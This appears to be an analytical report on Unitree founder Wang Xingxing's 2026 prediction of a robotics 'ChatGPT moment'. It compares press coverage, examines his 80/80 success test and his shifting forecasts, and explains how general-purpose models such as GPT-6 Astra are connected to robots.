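# Wang Xingxing's prediction of a "ChatGPT moment" for robots within one to two years

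## What Wang Xingxing said in Shanghai, and the background

Wang Xingxing is the founder and chief executive of Unitree, a Chinese company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. On October 12, 2026, at the opening of the 26th China International Industry Fair in Shanghai, he said that embodied intelligence could reach its tipping point within one or two years, "if fast". Embodied intelligence is an AI system's ability to perceive and act through a physical body such as a robot. Many people in robotics call such a tipping point a "ChatGPT moment", after the chatbot that made AI a household term in 2022. Wang added that GPT-7, the next major model he expects from the American company OpenAI, might solve the remaining problems outright when it comes out in 2027.

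Wang was answering the moderator of a round-table discussion. According to 钛媒体's *信仰加速，估值刹车*, a commentary published two days later, the moderator asked how long robots would need to turn from exhibits into products. The best-known part of Wang's answer was about technology instead, and that mismatch led to some of the imprecise reporting that followed.

### The wording

The longest direct quotation is in 黄 (2026), *宇树王兴兴，最新发声*, a short report for the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. Wang says AI has very large updates every month or two. He says GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had changed how people in robotics think, and that Unitree had put it on various robots with very good results. He expects the tipping point fairly soon, "if fast" possibly even within one or two years, because GPT-7 comes out next year and may "punch through" (*dachuan*) the problem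 of embodied intelligence. But he says Unitree and other companies are still running pilots in factories, and large-scale use needs better generalization and efficiency. He thinks the industry can very likely solve both in the next few years.

Generalization means succeeding with tasks, objects and places that differ from those in a robot's training or practice. Efficiency is roughly how much useful work the robot does in a given time.

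Wang hedged his forecast sentence in several places, and taken literally it gives the earliest date he considers possible. He named no latest date on October 12, so a tipping point in 2030 would not contradict him. The only reason he gave in that sentence was the arrival of a model that OpenAI had not released.

Other reports gave much the same account but differed in emphasis. In the Securities Times, *王兴兴最新发声：具身智能的技术临界点将在一两年内到来* (聂, 2026) left out GPT-7. *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？* (胡, 2026), from the financial news outlet Yicai, kept Wang's "may". The Shanghai news site The Paper paraphrased him more strongly in *宇树科技王兴兴：过去犯的最大的错是不够相信AI* (澎湃新闻, 2026), where GPT-7 is "very likely" to break through the present bottleneck. In English, China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) used "might". The South China Morning Post's version reached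 a wider audience through TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, where Wang says it is possible that "say, a GPT-7 model" could crack the problem. The word "say" makes GPT-7 an example of the kind of model that could bring about the tipping point, whereas the Chinese quotation gives it as the reason for expecting one.

The hedges suffered most in the headlines, and in Chinese as well as in English.

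| Report | Tipping point, in the text | GPT-7, in the text | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 黄, STAR Market Daily | possible even within one or two years, if fast | may punch through the problem | neutral: Wang's latest statement |
| 聂, Securities Times | possibly within one or two years, if fast | no mention | the tipping point "will" arrive within one or two years |
| 胡, Yicai | fairly soon, perhaps one or two years | may punch through the problem | GPT-7 "may" punch through; will the robot boom come early? |
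| 澎湃新闻, The Paper | possible even in one or two years, if fast | very likely to break the bottleneck | Wang's biggest mistake |
| China Daily | "could come within a year or two" | might completely solve the bottlenecks | "arriving in 1-2 yrs" |
| TechRadar | "within one or two years" | could possibly crack the problems | could happen in 2027, "being powered by" GPT-7 |

TechRadar's headline conflates Wang's separate predictions the most. It gives the year in which he expects GPT-7 as the year of the breakthrough, which shortens his "one or two years" to one.

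### The tipping point and large-scale use

In the Chinese reports, Wang makes two predictions with different dates, which 聂 separates most clearly. Wang says that what he calls the technical tipping point could come in one or two years if things go fast. He expects large-scale use in "the next few years", once robots generalize better and work more efficiently. 澎湃新闻 reported that Unitree began trial deployments in 2024, in car factories among other places, and that Wang said a full rollout would still take some time. According to China Daily, he is holding back because the robots still fall short in overall efficiency and versatility.

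He also said that commercial services may come before factories as a market for robots, and that homes will probably come last. The Paper's account puts industry and business services ahead of homes but doesn't rank the two. Wang again put commercial services first on October 22, at a conference Unitree held in Hangzhou, where he said they would move faster than either homes or industry, according to 界面's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026).

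At the same conference, Wang said that five to ten years often pass between a technological breakthrough and general use, according to *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026), a report in the business magazine 企业家杂志. His example was the internet, which had its stock bubble around 2000 and brought online shopping to most people around 2010. Adding five to ten years to a tipping point in late 2027 or 2028 puts general use of robots between 2032 and 2038. Wang did not make this calculation in public, and the result is a little at odds with "the next few years", unless he meant that engineers will have removed the obstacles by then and customers will follow later.

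The other speakers on the Shanghai panel expected slower progress. 胡 reports that Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robot company Sharpa, gave a ten-year horizon for robots in ordinary households. Wang Jian, who directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab, said the field was at an early stage and the form of the robots was immature.

Wang Xingxing told the Hangzhou audience he hopes that by the end of 2026 or in 2027, a person will be able to ask a Unitree robot to tidy a room and have it do so. A few robots could do this in a few homes even if homes are the last mass market to develop. Readers could easily mistake this hope for a forecast of household robots within a year.

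The phrase "ChatGPT moment" makes such mistakes more likely. China Daily traces it to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who in 2023 called ChatGPT the "iPhone moment" of AI. People then began to say "ChatGPT moment" for the point at which a technology moves from a concept to widespread adoption. By that definition, Wang would be predicting widespread adoption within one or two years, which he did not do. His own usage has also changed. *China's Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in June 2025 he described the moment as the time when humanoid robots "truly enter workplaces and homes". Two months later, in The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025), he compared the state of robotics to the one to three years before ChatGPT emerged, which is a remark about technology. By 2026 he had tied the phrase to a numerical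 test, in which a robot follows spoken or written instructions to complete about 80 percent of tasks in about 80 percent of unfamiliar settings. A robot could pass that test in laboratory trials long before many people owned one, so the rest of the discussion uses "ChatGPT moment" for the technical tipping point and treats mass use separately.

### "Not believing in AI enough"

According to all four Chinese reports of the panel, Wang said his biggest mistake in more than ten years was not believing in AI enough. He said his belief now grows by the day, and 澎湃新闻 reports him adding that even this is not enough. He wants Unitree to use AI as fully as it can, including for what he calls self-evolution, a loop in which AI agents write, test and improve robot software.

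He titled his Hangzhou speech "Believe, believe in AI as much as possible". He said that nearly everyone in the world, himself included, takes AI too lightly. Four or five years earlier, he said, he had recommended some AI shares to colleagues, and if they had believed more, some of Unitree's staff might now be at least ten times richer.

Wang had good reason to bring his dates forward after underestimating AI for ten years, and this explains why his forecasts changed. But the past error doesn't show how far he should move them, and he could overshoot. The results Unitree got when it connected GPT-6 to its robots are better evidence for his prediction, if they hold up.

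### Wang and Unitree

Wang grew up in Zhejiang, a province in eastern China. *Wang Xingxing, el niño que suspendía inglés y ahora lidera la robótica* (Otero, 2026), a profile in the Spanish business paper Cinco Días, describes him tinkering with homemade motors in a village there. He founded Unitree in Hangzhou, the provincial capital, in 2016, and the company began work on humanoid robots in 2023. He is its chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. In July 2026 he appeared on the cover of TIME next to the GD01, a large robot that a person can ride. *Unitree Robotics founder featured in TIME magazine* (China Daily, 2026) counts him among the few Chinese technology entrepreneurs to have appeared on the magazine's cover.

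Unitree became famous for robots that dance, run and fight. Its humanoids performed martial arts at the Spring Festival Gala, Chinese state television's New Year show, in February 2026. *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望两三年内到来* (任, 2026) reports a speech that July in which Wang said that Unitree had shipped more four-legged robots and more humanoids than any other company. He called its G1 the world's best-selling humanoid and said that the larger H1 had run at ten metres per second, a record. Otero also ranks Unitree first in two-legged robots, but the Reuters article *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says* (Baptista, Park and Chen) ranks it second in humanoids and first in robot dogs by shipments. The article also notes that most of Unitree's customers are universities and research institutes.

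Unitree's strength has been in the robot's body, meaning the joints, the motors and the software that keeps it balanced while it moves. That gives Wang a commercial interest in the prediction. 虎嗅's *王兴兴预言GPT-7将打穿具身，我们感受到焦虑在蔓延* (2026), a commentary first published the day after the Shanghai panel, considers what would happen if general AI companies took over the robot's brain. Makers of robot bodies could plug in a brain from outside and would come to resemble carmakers, while companies that sell only robot software would lose customers. A maker of bodies therefore has less to fear from GPT-7 than most of the industry, which makes it easier for Wang to welcome it. But Unitree is also working on its own robot models, so its interests are mixed.

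### General-purpose models, robot models and GPT-6 Astra

The excitement of autumn 2026 came from a general-purpose model, a large AI model trained on text, images and code for many uses, and not built for robots. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is trained on robot data, such as recordings of people guiding a robot arm through a task, and turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

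Until recently companies used the two kinds of model together. 虎嗅's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a survey of the industry's first fifty or so days with the new model, describes how a general-purpose model broke an instruction such as "draw a bridge" into steps, and a second model trained on robot data moved the arm. For each new task, a team had to collect data, train the model and debug the result. The resulting skill was narrow, and a VLA that could pick up a green cup might fail with a red one.

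OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the version of GPT-6 discussed here, on September 3, 2026. Soon afterwards, Thijs Simonian of OpenAI's robotics team posted a video in which Astra controlled an arm directly, without a separate robot model. The arm, which cost a few hundred dollars, drew the Golden Gate Bridge with a brush four times, each time on a new sheet. A camera recorded each attempt, and Astra reviewed the result and adjusted the force and position of the next strokes. The first drawing was crooked, the second had the outline of the bridge, and the towers and cables became clear in the last two.

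The video set off an argument about whether robots need their own models, and Wang spoke during that argument, less than six weeks after the release. One practitioner told 数智前线, the Chinese outlet that wrote the survey 虎嗅 published, that many founders of robot companies were very alarmed. The October 13 commentary criticizes both people who list the tasks Astra can do without mentioning how long it thinks and people who dismiss it because it is slow. The morning after Wang's remarks, the commentary's writers found their phones full of worried messages from friends in the industry.

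Unitree had sounded less optimistic in the summer. In Nikkei Asia's July report, *China's Unitree says "GPT moment" for robots remains years away*, Irving Chen, a regional director at the company, described language models as still poorly connected to robots. In August, Wang said that humanoids struggled to adapt to unfamiliar tasks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, Fortune). The company's tone changed after Astra, which fits Wang's own explanation for the change.

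### Unitree's trials of GPT-6

In Shanghai, Wang said only that Unitree had put GPT-6 on various robots and given them various tasks. The STAR Market Daily quoted him as calling the results "very good", while the paraphrases by 聂 and 胡 are closer to "not bad". He gave examples ten days later in Hangzhou.

In the main trial, a robot painted a picture. DoNews' *王兴兴：尽可能相信AI，我真的很害怕浪费每一天* quotes Wang's account of it. The team had GPT-6 control the robot directly, with "zero training", and the engineers were surprised when the robot changed colours and washed its brush by itself. Wang said nobody had programmed those actions. The robot saw a rinsing tray beside it, went over, cleaned the brush and carried on painting. 企业家杂志 describes a second trial, in which a robot recognized a Go board and placed the stones accurately on it.

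"Zero training" here means that Unitree did not train the model on the task or on the robot; the engineers told it what to do in a prompt. They still needed software to pass camera images to the model and its commands to the motors, which Wang did not describe. The brush-washing is interesting because a conventional program would do it only if someone had anticipated the need. If the robot did as Wang says, the model used general knowledge about painting, learned from text and pictures, to choose a useful action.

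DoNews doesn't give a success rate, number of attempts or running time for the painting, and the magazine's description of the Go trial has no figures either. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether the robot washes its brush every time or did it once after many failures. The choice of tasks also favours the model, because paint and Go stones stay where they are however long the model takes to respond, and a brushstroke can be a few millimetres off without ruining the picture. Wang's account is therefore decent evidence that a general-purpose model can plan and carry out a task on a robot without special training, but poor evidence about reliability or speed.

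Wang told the Hangzhou audience that large models already handle planning and navigation fairly well but still make mistakes when the robot has to work with its hands. Assembling precision parts is much harder than picking up an object, because the robot has to constantly adjust its movements to where the parts are and how hard they press against each other. Current models are weak at detecting such changes and correcting their errors in time.

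He said the central challenge was the "alignment" of a model's inputs and outputs with real robots. Alignment here means fitting the model to the robot, not to human values. The model has to receive data from the robot's cameras and other sensors in a form it can use, and its outputs have to reach the motors as movements that this particular robot can make, before the scene changes.

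## The 80 percent test and Wang's changing dates

Wang's first description of the ChatGPT moment included no number. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025, he said the moment would come when a robot could enter an unfamiliar room and, after a simple command, take someone a bottle of water or tidy up. The wording comes from an English translation of the speech in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025).

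Wang added a numerical threshold on November 5, 2025, at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai. According to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence*, a humanoid would have to complete about 80 percent of the tasks people give it in speech or writing, in a real place it does not know. China Daily's *Global experts chart future of humanoid robotics at CIIE forum* (2025) reports the threshold from the same speech as 80 percent success on unfamiliar tasks without prior training, which requires the tasks, rather than the place, to be new to the robot. If a robot had practised making beds in a thousand bedrooms, making one in a new bedroom would count under City News Service's version but not China Daily's.

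The second 80 percent appeared soon afterwards. The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026) also dates it to the Hongqiao forum, but neither of the two reports from the time mentions it. Wang was certainly using it by December. 纯钧 (2025), in *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来*, describes an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV in which he asked for 80 percent success on tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar environments, using only voice commands. He said robots did not need to reach 100 percent for the technology to count as general. Ning (2026), in *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’*, gives the same two figures in March 2026.

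In August 2026 Wang went back to a single 80 percent figure but set a harder condition on the place. *2026世界机器人大会 专题* (吴, 路 et al., 2026) quotes him as asking for about 80 percent of daily tasks in "any" unfamiliar environment or home. By October 22 he was using the double figure again, this time for 80 percent of "main tasks", according to 财经网's *王兴兴谈具身智能GPT时刻挑战* (2026). The discussion below uses the double version, the 80/80 test, because Wang has used it most often and most recently.

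### What Wang has not specified

None of these reports includes a list of tasks, and whoever writes the list largely decides the result. If 16 of 20 household tasks are fetching and carrying, a robot can pass without folding a shirt or cooking an egg. Wang Xingxing has variously referred to "tasks", "daily tasks" and "main tasks". Wang He, the founder of the Beijing robot company Galbot, has a better rule for choosing them. He told the August 2026 conference that the ChatGPT moment would mean a 70 to 80 percent success rate, with no practice, on tasks that people can do without special training. That rule excludes surgery and includes most housework. He added a condition that is missing from Wang Xingxing's test. With very little extra training, a person with no technical skills should be able to get the robot to a high success rate in their own home or workplace.

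The phrase "80 percent of tasks" is also ambiguous. It could describe a robot that always succeeds at 16 of 20 kinds of task and never at the other four, or one that fails at every kind of task one time in five. An owner can avoid giving the first robot the four kinds of task it cannot do. The second is much less useful, because the owner cannot predict which jobs it will fail, so someone has to check every one.

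Without a time limit, a robot that takes forty minutes to bring a glass of water still completes the task. Gao Jiyang, the founder of the robot company Galaxea (星海图), told the same August conference that robots work at about 70 or 80 percent of human efficiency, and he measures speed separately from generalization. A limit of, for example, twice the time a person needs would make Wang's test much harder for a model that pauses to compute before each movement.

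Retries can change the result even more. If a robot succeeds on 55 percent of its attempts and a failure leaves everything in place, allowing one retry raises its success rate to about 80 percent, because it fails twice in a row only about 20 percent of the time (0.45 × 0.45). With two retries, a success rate of 42 percent per attempt is enough to reach 80 percent. Real failures often disturb the scene, for example when the robot knocks the cup over, so retries help less in a kitchen than in this calculation. Still, two teams could honestly report 55 and 80 percent for the same robot if only the second allowed a retry.

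In August Wang said the robot must act autonomously, which rules out a remote operator. The other versions don't mention operators. A tester would still have to decide whether the robot may ask questions, and whether a person may free it when it gets stuck in a doorway. Wang also doesn't separate harmless failures from harmful ones, so leaving a plate in the sink counts the same as dropping it on the floor.

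*王兴兴低估了AI，梁文锋开始重估机器人* (何, 2026), an analysis published the morning after the Shanghai panel, proposes measures that would fill several of these gaps. They include how much usable work a robot produces in continuous operation, how long each task takes, how often a person has to take over, and how much of its ability a model keeps when moved to a different robot. 何 would also check whether the robot reliably refuses dangerous instructions, which no version of Wang's test covers.

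### Fifty homes and a thousand tasks

In a hypothetical trial with 20 tasks in each of 50 homes the robot has never seen, the robot would pass the 80/80 test by completing 16 tasks (80 percent of 20) in each of 40 homes (80 percent of 50). It could fail every task in the other ten homes and still pass, with 640 successes (16 × 40) in 1,000 tasks, an overall success rate of 64 percent.

A robot with a much better average can also fail. If it completes all 20 tasks in 39 homes and 15 tasks in each of the other 11, it has 945 successes but is one home short of passing. Under the August wording, if "any" home is taken literally, the robot needs at least 16 successes in each of the 50 homes.

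| Successes per home | Total out of 1,000 | 80/80 test | August 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in 40 homes, none in 10 | 640 | passes | fails |
| 15 in all 50 | 750 | fails | fails |
| 16 in all 50 | 800 | passes | passes |
| 20 in 39 homes, 15 in 11 | 945 | fails | fails |

The double threshold makes some sense for a company that sells robots, since it counts the places where a robot would be useful and ignores how badly the robot does elsewhere. But robotics researchers usually publish an average over tasks, and nobody can convert that average into a result on Wang's test without knowing how the successes are spread across places.

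A robot with exactly an 80 percent chance of success at every task in every home, independently each time, would very probably fail the test. In any one home, it would complete 16 or more of the 20 tasks only about 63 percent of the time, because it would often complete just 14 or 15. Over 50 homes, it would reach 16 in about 31 or 32. To reach 16 in about 40 homes on average, it would need a success rate of roughly 84 percent per task.

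A single demonstration, such as Unitree's painting robot, is very weak evidence that a robot would pass the test, because it covers only one of the thousand tasks in one place. A robot that succeeds 40 percent of the time needs an average of two and a half takes to produce a clean video. Even a full session in one home is weak evidence. A robot with a 65 percent chance of completing each of 20 tasks has about a one-in-eight chance of completing at least 16, and a company that tried several homes could show the best one. A reliable test would require someone independent to choose the homes and tasks beforehand and publish every failure.

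### Wang's forecasts from August 2025 to November 2026

In the August 2025 speech, Wang said the moment could come in one to three years if things went fast, or three to five at most. Later accounts condensed his estimate differently. Geopolitechs' summary of the speech gives two to five years, and The Next Web wrote that he had been "talking about two years".

At the Hongqiao forum that November, Wang said that anyone who reached the goal "next year or the year after" would lead the world in embodied AI, but he did not forecast when it would be reached. The following month, in the CCTV interview, he said the moment could arrive within one or two years.

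By spring he had become more cautious. CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) reported on April 2 that he expected the ChatGPT moment within two to three years, and he repeated the figure in Xi'an on July 22. 任 writes that he hoped for it "within two or three years". IT之家's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”有望最快两三年内到来* (2026) adds "at the fastest", which makes the estimate a best case. On August 20, back at the World Robot Conference, he confirmed that two to three years was the fast case and gave five to ten years as the slow one.

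Wang returned to the subject repeatedly after predicting "one or two years" in Shanghai on October 12. In Hangzhou on October 22, according to 中华网's *王兴兴：最快明年机器人就能整理房间* (2026), he predicted that large models would solve physical AI in one year if fast and three if slow. The headline of 企业家杂志's report on the same event gives two or three years. He also spoke that day about robots tidying rooms, and reports differ on how strongly he put it. 中华网 reports that he hoped a robot would do it on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027, while 财经网 reports that he expected this might be possible by then "if fast". Tidying one room would meet his August 2025 description but not the 80/80 test.

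On November 9, Wang said AI would enter the physical world in 2027 if progress is fast, perhaps in 2028 if it is slow, and in about five years at the latest, according to 央视财经's *酒店洗衣机器人上岗王兴兴预测物理AI明年或迎突破* (2026), a short item about a hotel laundry robot in Shanghai. "Entering the physical world" is looser than the 80/80 test, so this forecast would be easier to fulfil. Eight days later, at a business summit of the Asia-Pacific group APEC, he said that generalization was nearing a new critical point but gave no date, according to 凤凰网科技's *机器人进家门就能干活？* (2026).

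His boldest statement came on November 30, at a business forum in Beijing. 中国经营报's *时隔三个月 王兴兴大幅提前机器人应用时间表* (2026) quotes him as saying that robots might pass the 80/80 test as early as 2027, with a "very large" probability of passing it in 2027 or 2028. 张 (2026), in *王兴兴：未来几年，机器人在家庭场景的落地空间和发展速度，可能会超过其他行业*, reports the same passage slightly more softly, as "very hopeful". If the stronger version is right, Wang has gone well beyond what he said in Shanghai. He gave no latest date there, and his slow case in Hangzhou ten days later ran to October 2029. If robots have not passed the test by the end of 2028, that would now count heavily against his forecast.

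In the table, the calendar dates come from adding Wang's numbers of years to the day he spoke.

| Date of statement | Fast case | Slow case or limit | New evidence he cited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1–3 years (August 2026 to August 2028) | 3–5 years at most (August 2030) | video-generating models | Geopolitechs |
| November 5, 2025 | no forecast | none | none | City News Service |
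| December 2025 | 1–2 years (December 2026 to December 2027) | none | none | 纯钧 |
| April 2, 2026 | 2–3 years (April 2028 to April 2029) | none | none | CGTN |
| July 22, 2026 | 2–3 years (July 2028 to July 2029) | none | none | 任 |
| August 20, 2026 | 2–3 years (August 2028 to August 2029) | 5–10 years (August 2031 to August 2036) | none for the longer range | 吴 and colleagues |
| October 12, 2026 | 1–2 years (October 2027 to October 2028) | none | GPT-6 | China Daily |
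| October 22, 2026 | 1 year (October 2027) | 3 years (October 2029) | Unitree's trials of GPT-6 | 中华网 |
| November 9, 2026 | 2027 | 2028 if slow; about 5 years at the latest (late 2031) | none | 央视财经 |
| November 30, 2026 | 2027 | "very large" probability by the end of 2028; no latest date | AI models that improve themselves | 中国经营报 |

### The fast case and the slow case

News reports in October compared Wang's "one or two years" with the "two to three" he had given in August and concluded that he had brought the date forward. The early end of his range had indeed moved up by about ten months. But he had also said "one or two years" in December 2025, and compared with that forecast, the October one put the moment ten months later.

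Wang's slow case has moved much further than his fast one. In August 2025 he gave 2030 as the limit. A year later he put the slow case at 2036, and nine weeks after that, in Hangzhou, he cut it to 2029. Phrasing may explain some of the movement, since "if slow" need not mean "at the latest", and on November 9 he gave a separate figure for each. Even so, the cut from ten years to three is far larger than the change in the fast case, and it got much less attention. Either Wang learned a great deal from GPT-6 in those nine weeks, or he had no firm view of the slow case in August. The second explanation is more likely, because he returned to five years on November 9, 18 days after Hangzhou.

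None of these forecasts has failed yet, because the December 2025 range runs until the end of 2027 and the August 2025 range until 2030. But the earliest date in the August range passed in August 2026 with no robot able to do what Wang described, and the earliest date in the December range has now arrived too. On November 30 Wang said robots still need some training when they meet a new setting. The most optimistic reading of his words has now failed twice, which is a reason to be careful with the 2027 date in his latest statement.

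### The evidence behind each change

Wang lengthened his estimate between December 2025 and April 2026, but he gave no reason in the reports of either statement. The obstacles he listed in March were old and do not explain the change. Ning reports him saying that models had to understand tasks and actions better, that companies had to use video, simulation and other data more efficiently, and that reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error, had to build on earlier skills. He had already complained in August 2025 that robots start reinforcement learning from scratch with each new task.

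In August 2026 Wang explained in more detail why the moment had not come. He said models could reach nearly 100 percent success with enough data from a fixed setting, but the rate fell sharply when the object or the surroundings changed a little. *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来* (高, 2026) also reports his closing remark that development would go faster than he was estimating. This is an odd remark, because a forecaster who expects faster progress than his estimate can shorten the estimate. It suggests that he was already leaning towards earlier dates before GPT-6 came out.

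Only the October change is supported by a clear new fact. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two weeks after the August speech, and Wang could cite that release and Unitree's own trials. In addition to the painting and board-game trials, 中华网's account of the Hangzhou speech mentions a robot that found its way through unfamiliar rooms by itself. Navigation is relevant to the 80/80 test because it involves an unfamiliar place, but it does not require the robot to touch anything.

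何 thinks Wang, who had long believed that AI was the main obstacle, changed his mind about how fast AI improves and how readily that improvement carries over to robots. In this reading, where GPT-6 came from matters more than what it can already do. Unitree can collect data and train its own models, but it doesn't control when OpenAI releases the next one, so the timetable for robots now depends partly on companies outside robotics. 何 still concludes that the tipping point has not arrived and that the new results have changed only its probability.

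韩工观察, a columnist for the technology site TMTPost, is more critical. In *具身智能，卡在哪* (2026), the columnist objects that the timetable for robots now moves forward with each new GPT version, and that the market is mistaking progress in models for progress in robots. The objection is somewhat persuasive against Wang's remark about GPT-7, which OpenAI had not released, but less so against the rest of what he said in October, which drew on Unitree's trials of GPT-6 on actual robots.

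By November 30, Wang was also arguing that the leading AI companies now have their models write, test and train new versions, and that Unitree had begun to do something similar with robot software. If this works, progress could speed up even without GPT-7. But Wang described it mainly as something the company could build, with thousands or tens of thousands of robots taking part, and he gave no measurement of how much faster robots had learned.

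### Other people's dates

Jensen Huang thinks the moment has already come. On January 5, 2026, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, the Nvidia chief said that the "ChatGPT moment for physical AI is here", meaning that machines had begun to understand, reason and act in the real world. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) notes that he was launching new chips and AI models for self-driving cars at the time, and that he named robotaxis among the first beneficiaries. Huang and Wang give different dates mainly because they define the moment differently. A self-driving car acts in the physical world, but it avoids touching things and isn't expected to do tasks like tidying a room. Huang's definition also requires only that machines have begun to act in the real world, whereas Wang's requires an 80 percent success rate.

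The closest comparison is with Wang He of Galbot, who in August 2026 expected the moment by 2028. His threshold of 70 to 80 percent resembles Wang Xingxing's. His reason is that he expects more data and computing power to produce a jump in ability, and better training after the main training run to make that ability useful in particular places. Galbot is working on what he calls a world action model, which learns both from recordings of robot movements and from ordinary video without such recordings.

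Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, predicted a similar date. CnTechPost's *SenseTime co-founder predicts robot 'ChatGPT moment' still 2 years away* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he thought humanoid robotics needed about two more years of breakthroughs, which points to the spring of 2028. He said the bottleneck was a shortage of data. Ace Robotics, a company that SenseTime backs, plans to have 10 million hours of data by 2027. In November 2025, he told the Hongqiao forum that robot makers should agree early on common data formats and reference designs, since carmakers such as Tesla benefit from millions of vehicles that collect data in the same way.

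Gao Jiyang made a narrower forecast that will be easier to check. He said in August 2026 that a robot needs about ten hours of extra training to learn a long task, and that the industry could cut this to one hour in 2027, or even manage with a small amount of data. He based this on the previous 18 months, when developers had released more than 100 open-source base models and the models had improved markedly about every three months. Cutting training to one hour per task would make robots far cheaper to set up, but it would not meet Wang's test, which allows no extra training.

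Others expect slower progress. Xiang Shaoqing, speaking on the same panel where Wang made his October forecast, said robots would take ten years to reach ordinary households. His forecast is about widespread use, so it doesn't contradict Wang's. Unitree's own Irving Chen said in July that the moment was still years away, but that was before GPT-6.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What should happen | When | Main reason |
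|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world | already here | none beyond the definition |
| Wang Xiaogang, SenseTime | March 2026 | a ChatGPT moment for humanoids | about two years (early 2028) | breakthroughs and more data |
| Wang He, Galbot | August 2026 | 70–80 percent success without practice | by 2028 | more data and computing power |
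| Gao Jiyang, Galaxea | August 2026 | a long task learned in one hour of extra training | 2027 | rapid improvement in base models |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | November 2026 | the 80/80 test | very probably 2027 or 2028 | better general-purpose models and self-improvement |

Three founders therefore put roughly the same event in or around 2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence for Wang Xingxing's prediction because they disagree about the main obstacle. Wang Xiaogang says the field lacks data. Wang Xingxing said in August 2025 that the industry paid too much attention to data and too little to model design, and he now expects much of the answer to come from general-purpose models built by other companies. If the main obstacle is a lack of data from real robots, a new GPT may do little to remove it. The Next Web also doubts the agreement on the 80 percent figure, and suggests that it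 may be an engineering consensus or may just have become an industry talking point.

All these forecasters also have something to sell, whether robots, robot software or the chips used to train them. Two to three years is a convenient forecast for them because it is soon enough to interest investors but far enough away that nobody expects a product this year. The forecasts of Wang He and Wang Xiaogang have one advantage over Wang Xingxing's, which is that they were public before GPT-6, so the autumn's excitement cannot have influenced them.

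### Wang's commercial interest

Wang runs a listed company whose value depends heavily on what people expect robots to do. He also has a more specific reason to speak well of general-purpose models. According to 何, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has taken a strategic stake in Unitree, and the two have signed a memorandum to cooperate on general AI, robots and large models. If such models come to control robots, Unitree already has a partner that builds them.

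But hype alone doesn't explain the timing of his forecasts. He lengthened his timeline in April and July 2026, before the listing, when a founder who only wanted to excite investors would have kept to December's "one or two years". He gave his most cautious forecast on August 20, the day after Unitree's shares rose almost sixfold on their debut. He also admitted that day that the company was "lagging behind" in putting physical AI models to use, according to *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Reuters that Wang was "notably sober" compared with the mood around him. The shares fell about 19 percent that day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, though a fall after such a rise would be unsurprising whatever Wang said.

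A more suspicious reading is that Wang was managing shareholders' expectations. A chief executive has good reason to lower them straight after a listing, when disappointing shareholders is a greater risk than failing to excite them, and to raise them again once the share price has dropped. 中华网 reports that the shares fell for a time after the debut and began to recover in the week before October 22, roughly when Wang became more optimistic. The release of GPT-6 can also explain the change without any such motive, and the timing fits both explanations.

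Wang's commercial interest probably affects which markets he promotes more than it affects the date he predicts. In October he ranked homes behind commercial services. On November 30, according to 张, he said that over the next few years robots might have more room to grow and develop faster in homes than in other industries. He cited no new home trial to explain the reversal, and in the same speech he said that manufacturing, reliability and after-sales service would still take time to sort out once the technology was ready.

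## How a general-purpose language model controls a robot

Wang moved his predicted dates earlier after Unitree connected GPT-6 to its robots. A language model produces text, but a robot needs commands for each of its motors many times a second, so something has to turn the text into motor commands. Engineers have divided this work in several ways since 2022, and the language model's share has grown.

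### From planning to movement

In April 2022, months before ChatGPT, researchers at Google released SayCan, in which a language model planned a robot's actions but relied on other software to carry them out. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how the model broke a job into small steps. To clean up a spill, for example, the robot first had to get a rag and go to the spill, and the model used general knowledge to rule out a placemat as a rag. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, add that SayCan chose each skill with the help of learned estimates of what the robot could do. Later systems had language models write short control programs, but engineers still had to hand-code the geometry that determined the exact grasping points.

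Google's RT-2 removed that division in 2023. The researchers took a model that could already handle text and images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given an instruction and a camera image, it then produced a series of numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model (VLA). According to Williams, its largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

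GPT-6 Astra also outputs numbers, but the teams that connected it to robots did not train it on demonstrations first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as a leader in computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) says the model had no special training for robots. Outsiders can't check this, and OpenAI has a robotics team, so some robot data may have gone into the model. The experiments support the narrower claim that a user can connect Astra to a robot arm it was not set up for and get useful movements.

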